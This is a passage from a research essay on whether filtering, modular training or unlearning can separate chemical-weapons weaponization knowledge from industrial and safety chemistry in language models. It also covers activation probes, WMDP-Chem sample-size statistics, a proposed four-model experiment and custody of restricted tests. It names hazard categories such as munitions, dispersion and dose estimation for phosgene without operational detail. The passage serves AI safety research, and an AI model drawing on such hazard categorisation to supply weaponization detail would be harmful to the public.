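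The modules worked on the stories, but switching one off removed only part of the model's ability. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, GRAM still had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen them. Both models had learned most of what they needed from stories about other things. Similarly, a model with good general chemistry could probably predict much of the text about weaponizing phosgene without the module for it. Removing a module has a larger effect in larger models, because they learn more of what is specific to each subject, so the result is less discouraging than the small stories model alone would suggest.

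GRAM has one advantage for closely related categories. The production module is off while GRAM trains on labelled weaponization texts, and vice versa, so neither module can come to depend on the other. Deleting one should therefore do little harm to the other, even if both concern phosgene. The facts they share have to sit either in both modules or in the core. Deletion works well if they are in both, but facts in the core survive it, and a user can still combine them.

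So routing would probably leave some weaponization knowledge in the model instead of removing useful chemistry along with it. That may suit a developer who wants to protect industrial chemistry, but the benefit would probably be uneven across the four parts of weaponization knowledge. Munitions design has little to do with general chemistry, so most of it could end up in the module. Dose and dispersion would mostly stay in the core, because toxicology papers and ventilation manuals cover them too. A production module would have a similar but larger problem, since general chemistry textbooks cover most of what it was meant to contain. A developer could route those textbooks to the module as well, but deleting it would then remove ordinary chemistry.

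There may also be too little text to train a module. Each of the four modules in the main experiment learned from about 40 million tokens. The earlier filtering example assumed 5,000 weaponization documents, which would provide only 5 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. Roland and colleagues repeated their text, and the developer could repeat these documents more often, but nobody has shown that a module can learn a subject from so little text.

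GRAM may work better than filtering when documents are hard to label. In another test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and let the core and all the modules learn from the rest. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. They tentatively attribute the difference to absorption, in which a module that has specialized in a subject takes up much of what the model learns from similar text, even when that text is unlabelled. Earlier work on selective gradient masking supports this explanation.

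The test result might not hold if a developer left accident reports and war histories about phosgene unlabelled and relied on training to divide their contents between the modules. The unlabelled virology papers in the test were presumably much like the labelled ones, whereas an accident report that describes both a plant and its victims is unlike a typical document of either category. The two modules might absorb its contents in ways the developer did not intend or notice.

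### Detecting hazardous chemistry in activations

Some indirect evidence comes from studies that examine a model's activations without trying to remove anything. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from those activations. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect harmful intent while a model is still writing its answer, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, running it takes very little extra compute.

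Earlier probes often raised false alarms when a harmless conversation contained a few dangerous-sounding technical words. He and colleagues averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the average of the eight most suspicious windows, so that one word could not decide the result. They also penalized isolated spikes in harmless conversations. In chemistry, their probe beat the previous leading probe on three models by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on a measure that emphasizes low rates of false alarms.

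The results show that models represent requests for help with chemical weapons differently from ordinary chemistry questions. That is useful for controlling access, but it provides little evidence about whether models also represent production and weaponization differently. The chemical training set gave requests about synthesis, procurement and deployment the same harmful label, so the probe was not trained to distinguish them.

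The comparison was also fairly easy because the harmful examples concerned chemical warfare agents, while the harmless ones came from general chemistry collections, exams and everyday chats. A probe could do well partly by detecting that the topic was warfare agents. The topic would not distinguish a factory engineer from an attacker if both were discussing phosgene.

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* reports a different kind of evidence. It measured the perplexity that twelve open-weight models assigned to 2,000 chemical structures, half of them toxic. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

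perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

All twelve models gave lower perplexity to the toxic compounds, which means they predicted those structures with more confidence. The study calls this a systemic vulnerability and suggests patterns in the training data may be the cause.

A simple explanation is that people write more about substances that harm them. Regulators, doctors and toxicologists write at length about a known carcinogen, while an obscure harmless compound may appear in a single catalogue. The study also sorted its chemicals by GHS08, the international "health hazard" symbol, which marks dangers such as cancer and organ damage. Substances that kill quickly carry the skull and crossbones instead, so the toxic group is a poor stand-in for chemical weapons. Being confident about a compound's structure is also different from knowing how to make it or use it against people.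 The study therefore gives almost no evidence on whether the two categories are separate.

### Why detection does not imply clean removal

A probe that could tell production text from weaponization text about phosgene would not prove that the model stores the two kinds of knowledge separately, as a simple calculation shows.

Let production text produce an activation a, and weaponization text an activation b. Both are lists of numbers with length 1, and their overlap a·b is 0.8, where 1 would mean identical and 0 would mean nothing in common. These figures are invented. A probe can score each text by multiplying its activation by b − a:

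production text: a·(b − a) = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

weaponization text: b·(b − a) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

If random variation between texts is small, the probe is almost always right when it labels every text with a positive score as weaponization. Suppose the developer then tries to remove weaponization by deleting the direction b from the activations. This also removes the part of a that lies along b, leaving a − 0.8b. Its squared length is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so production keeps only 36% of its signal.

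The developer could instead delete only the part of b that production does not share. This leaves production unharmed, but weaponization text still produces 0.8a, which is 64% of its original signal. The table also shows the calculation for a small overlap of 0.1.

| Overlap | What the developer deletes | Production signal left | Weaponization signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | All of the weaponization direction | 36% | 0% |
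| 0.8 | Only the unshared part | 100% | 64% |
| 0.1 | All of the weaponization direction | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | Only the unshared part | 100% | 1% |

The probe works whether the overlap between the two kinds of text is small or large, because it needs just one consistent difference between them. Clean removal is possible only when the overlap is small, since the two must share almost nothing the model needs.

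The probe can also mislead the developer after the removal. With an overlap of 0.8, removing the unshared part leaves weaponization text with a score of 0.8a·(b − a) = −0.16, so the probe classifies it as production. The category would seem to the developer to have disappeared from the activations, even though most of the knowledge remained. Li and colleagues found something comparable in computer security. Their classifiers detected little of the knowledge in the unlearned models, but fine-tuning restored it.

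Knowledge in a real model is spread over many layers and directions, so the percentages should not be taken literally. Knowledge of munitions probably overlaps little with knowledge of production. For dose and dispersion, the overlap with toxicology and safety engineering may be more worrying than the overlap with production. A probe trained to separate weaponization from production could miss the overlap with toxicology and safety engineering entirely, and a developer who relied on it might keep the model useful to a plastics engineer but make it less useful to a fire crew.

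## An experiment that would decide between the boundaries

A limited search found no published study that removes one category of chemical knowledge from a model and measures the effect on another. Unlearning papers tend to treat chemistry as a single subject. *ICCU* (2026), for instance, describes WMDP-Chem simply as one subset of the WMDP benchmark.

The closest experiment to this one is in the WMDP paper, which reports chemistry scores after unlearning biology and computer security. Li and colleagues tested RMU and three other methods on Zephyr-7B. The table shows how far each score fell, in percentage points.

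| Method | Biology (target) | Computer security (target) | Chemistry (not a target) | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.5 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 19.9 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| SSD | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| LLMU | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 13.4 |

SSD, which weakens the weights that matter more for hazardous text than for harmless text, lowered the chemistry score almost as much as the biology score. The general exam score fell even further, so SSD probably just damaged the model. RMU didn't lower the chemistry score, so these results reflect the methods more than how the subjects relate. An experiment on production and weaponization would have to distinguish the effects of the removal method from overlap between the two kinds of knowledge.

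### Four models trained alike

The design that follows is a proposal, and nobody has run it. A research group would train four models from scratch, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens:

- one on the complete training data;
- one without production knowledge of the three industrial chemicals;
- one without weaponization knowledge of them;
- one without either.

Data filtering suits this experiment better than unlearning. If an unlearned model still answered questions about munitions, the researchers couldn't tell whether the knowledge was hard to separate from other knowledge or the unlearning method was weak. A filter can also fail, but the researchers can read a sample of the text it kept to see what it missed.

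Modular training would take less compute, because a single run with one GRAM module for production and another for weaponization would give all four models. But the result would depend partly on how well the training had sorted knowledge into the modules, so modular training would be better as a follow-up than as the main experiment.

The group would also need training data that outsiders can inspect, such as the Apertus collection. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*) also release the code that prepares it. The group couldn't save money by starting from a released Apertus model, though, because that model was presumably trained on the text in question.

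The main practical difficulty is model size. Removing data can't reduce the score of a model that only guesses at hazardous questions, so the complete-data model must be large enough to score well above chance (25%) in every category. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are probably near the minimum size.

### The table of cross-effects

The result would be a table in which each entry is a fall in accuracy:

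F(i, j) = accuracy of the complete-data model on category j − accuracy of the model trained without category i on category j

The entry measures how well the removal worked when i and j are the same, and how much it affected something else when they differ. Besides production and weaponization, the table needs a column for safety and toxicology and one for general knowledge.

In both of the invented examples below, the complete-data model answers 65% of the questions in every column. Guessing gives 25%, so losing knowledge can lower a score by at most 40 points. If the columns started at different levels, the researchers would have to rescale each score relative to guessing.

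This is roughly what clean separation would look like:

| Removed | Production | Weaponization | Safety and toxicology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Weaponization | 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 31 | 4 | 0 |

And this is entanglement:

| Removed | Production | Weaponization | Safety and toxicology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 30 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
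| Weaponization | 12 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Both | 33 | 35 | 24 | 1 |

The fourth model could reveal a pattern that the other three could not. Suppose weaponization scores fell by 4 points without production texts, by 6 without weaponization texts, and by 30 without both. Either body of text would then be enough to teach the answers, and a developer who removed only one would gain very little.

Those who would remove only weaponization knowledge predict roughly the second row of the first table. Their case depends most on the safety and toxicology score, where a loss of 2 points would answer most of the emergency planner's objection and a loss of 16 would largely confirm it. They should expect results to differ across parts of weaponization knowledge. For example, the results for munitions might resemble the first table, while those for dose-to-casualty estimation resemble the second. The researchers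 should therefore score munitions, targeting, dissemination and dose-to-casualty estimation separately.

The proposal to remove production knowledge is harder to test this way. Its supporters predict a large fall in production and small falls in the harmless columns, and they would welcome any fall in weaponization. But the fall in production is also the main drawback of their policy, so even a first row that matched their predictions exactly wouldn't show that the broad version is right. To test the narrow version, the researchers could split the production column into industrial and improvised production, remove only texts on improvised production, and see whether the model could still answer questions about it. If it could, it would be deriving the answers from industrial chemistry.

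Two results would support leaving the knowledge in place. The table may show entanglement, or it may show a clean separation that disappears when the model can look things up. To test for the second result, the researchers should ask every question twice, once with no help and once with web search or a relevant document in the prompt. If a 30-point fall in score shrank to 3 points with search, there would be little reason to filter a model that its developer serves with search switched on.

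No version of the table can show what attackers lack. Even if every entry were clean, a developer would still need other evidence to decide whether removing either kind of knowledge is worthwhile.

### Controls and a harmless stand-in

A filtered model could score lower just because it trained on less text, or because two training runs never give quite the same model. As a first control, the researchers therefore remove an equal amount of text at random. They need a separate control for each filter, because a production filter removes far more text than a weaponization filter does. If removing random text lowers chemistry scores by 3 points, they can't attribute a cross-effect of 3 points to the content that the filter removed.

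In the second control, the researchers replace the production texts with texts on how industry makes harmless substances, and the weaponization texts with military writing unrelated to chemicals. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar in biology to keep the amount of science constant. If performance on safety and toxicology recovers with replacement, the earlier loss came from having less chemistry overall, which a developer can fix easily. If it doesn't recover, the model was learning about safety from the removed texts themselves.

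With one random control and one replacement control for each filter, the experiment needs eight kinds of model, each trained several times. If accuracy in a category varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, however many questions the test contains. Averaging three runs of each kind reduces the margin to 1.6 points but requires 24 training runs, so the researchers might first try the whole design on small models and a harmless subject.

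Li and colleagues have published materials for unlearning research on harmless subjects. They took physics, law and economics questions from MMLU and assembled texts to forget from openly licensed textbooks. They also measured performance on a related subject that the model should keep. The table shows how many points Zephyr-7B's scores fell after RMU.

| Subject removed | Fall in that subject | Related subject | Fall in related subject |
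|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11.8 | Mathematics | 5.4 |
| Law | 28.9 | Jurisprudence | 34.3 |
| Economics | 32.9 | Econometrics | 4.4 |

The model lost more jurisprudence than law, which shows how badly RMU can miss its target when subjects are close. But each line shows the effect in only one direction, because Li and colleagues didn't also remove jurisprudence and measure law. They also chose subjects that are fairly separate from the rest of the exam, whereas a stand-in for phosgene should overlap with other subjects.

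Paint pigments would be a better stand-in, because there are two bodies of knowledge about the same substances. Manufacturers have written a great deal about how to make pigments, while a much smaller, specialized literature explains how conservators use them to date paintings and expose forgeries. The second body draws on the first, because a painting can't be older than the pigments in it. It also draws on ordinary optics and chemistry, much as casualty estimates draw on toxicology. The researchers could publish every document, question and model.

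Success with pigments would show that filtering can separate knowledge of how to make a substance from knowledge of how to use it in at least one case where the two overlap, but not that it can do so for phosgene. Failure would be more informative, because there is little reason to think the separation would be easier for toxic gases.

### Why WMDP-Chem is too small

WMDP-Chem already has questions on both bodies of knowledge, so it is the obvious test to use. Its 408 questions fall into eight categories, or 51 each on average. For a model that answers about half of the questions correctly, the 95% margin on its accuracy is:

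margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With n = 51 this is about 14 points in either direction. The true counts, from the appendix to the WMDP paper, are uneven.

| Category | Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 127 | 9 |
| Synthesis | 78 | 11 |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 12 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 15 |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | 15 |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | 21 |
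| Purification | 19 | 22 |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | 25 |

Grouping the categories reduces the margin of error a little. Production knowledge has 118 questions, which gives a margin of 9 points, but weaponization knowledge has only the 65 questions on deployment.

The experiment has to compare models, which takes more questions than measuring one. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, at the usual 5% level of significance. If each model answers its own separate set of questions, each set needs about:

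n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. Each 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy. By the same formula, 65 questions are enough to detect a fall of about 25 points. A fall that large would take a model from 50% to guessing, so the test could reliably detect only a complete loss of weaponization knowledge.

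In practice the models would all answer the same questions, which reduces the number a good deal. Some questions are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and neither kind says anything about the difference between them. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If D is their share of the test and d is the difference to detect, then:

n ≈ 7.85 × D / d²

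Two unrelated models at 50% accuracy would disagree in this way on half of the questions, so the test would again need 1,570 questions. If the two models being compared disagree on 15%, about 470 questions are enough. Suppose that, out of 600 questions, the complete-data model alone is right on 60 and the filtered model alone is right on 30. The difference is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Without pairing, the margin would be nearly 6, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were equally good.

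How much pairing helps depends on the models. Two models that are both guessing disagree on 37.5% of questions, so small models with little chemical knowledge would need nearly 1,200 questions per category. This is another reason to train models large enough to know the material.

Even with 15% disagreement, the smallest fall WMDP-Chem could detect is about 13 points in weaponization and 10 in production. That is enough to distinguish the two invented tables by their largest entries, but not to measure the small cross-effects on which the choice of boundary may depend.

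A larger test seems affordable. WMDP cost over $200,000 for 3,668 questions, or roughly $55 each, so 500 questions on each of the four parts of weaponization knowledge would cost about $110,000 at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the questions need stricter security and experts who are harder to find.

### How model reports use WMDP-Chem

Developers still use WMDP-Chem as a general indicator of hazardous chemistry knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it alongside biology tests and no other chemistry test. The model under review, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, scored 64.6% (±4.5 points) on WMDP-Chem. Three other open models scored between 65.9% and 76.5%. Meta used these scores and the biology results to argue that releasing the model would add little risk beyond what is already available.

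*Beam Model Technical Report* gives a score of 62.4% for Reflection's own model, and the scores of all the models compared range from 58.6% to 78.2%. The top three models are within 1.2 points of one another, so their order means little with only 408 questions. The report lists the topics the benchmark covers, from synthesis to deployment, but doesn't give a score for each topic. Meta also reports only the total score.

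The two reports also used different test methods. Reflection recorded which answer letter each model assigned the highest probability, without letting it write anything. Meta had its models write out their answers, with room for long reasoning. Meta's method is closer to how people use a model, and it lets the model work out what it doesn't remember. In the four-model experiment, if a model seemed to lack a category of knowledge under Reflection's method but to have it under Meta's, that would be evidence that the model was inferring the missing knowledge.

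Xu and colleagues report a single WMDP accuracy for each Apertus model, pooled across all three subjects. Chemistry makes up 11% of the questions. If every question counts equally, a model that lost all its hazardous chemistry knowledge, falling from 65% to guessing on those questions, would drop only about 4 points on the pooled score. If it lost only the knowledge tested by the deployment questions, it would drop 0.7 points.

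Scoring models by category would require labeling each question but no new model runs. With so few questions, any one model's weaponization score would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which may be a good reason not to rely heavily on it. But if developers published right and wrong answers by category for many models, researchers could at least see whether the two kinds of knowledge increase together as models improve.

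### Who could hold a restricted test

A good public test of weaponization knowledge would be a hazard, since the correct answers would teach some of what the developer wants to remove. Li and colleagues therefore published only questions near the boundary of what is sensitive. In biology, they also used 122 questions they judged too dangerous to release as a private check. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public sets, both before and after unlearning. The agreement is only approximate, because the margin of error with 122 questions is around 9 points. They report no such check for chemistry.

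Outside organizations already hold restricted tests in other fields. Reflection used biology tests from SecureBio and 50 hacking challenges that the security firm Irregular has never published. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data, so a model can't do well by memorizing them. For a trial of biological planning, the consultancy Nemesys Insights helped Reflection write a scoring guide that left out several key steps in case the guide leaked.

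A developer could keep the test in-house. Meta and outside experts wrote private biology questions that follow the phases of an attack, from acquiring an agent to processing and storing it. They replaced the dangerous agents with similar but less harmful ones. A chemistry test would need a similar structure, although Meta publishes only total scores. If a developer keeps the test in-house, outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own model.

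A national defence laboratory that works on protection seems the most suitable holder for the chemical weapons questions. Its staff already know the material, it has secure premises, and protection is a permitted purpose under the Convention. The OPCW has more international legitimacy, but it answers to nearly every government, and some might object to a collection of questions about how to use chemicals as weapons. A private test maker could work faster than either, but would have to recruit people with the right experience and satisfy export-control lawyers.

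The test's holder should run the models on its own computers. Pairing requires the result for each question, but the holder can count the disagreements and release only the totals. It should also limit how often a developer may submit a model. A company that could try a hundred versions of its filter would end up with one that removes the answers to this test but might leave most of the knowledge in place.

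The pigment study should come first. It would involve no dangerous material, and a defence laboratory has little reason to write 2,000 secret questions until someone has shown that a filter can separate information about making a substance from information about using it.
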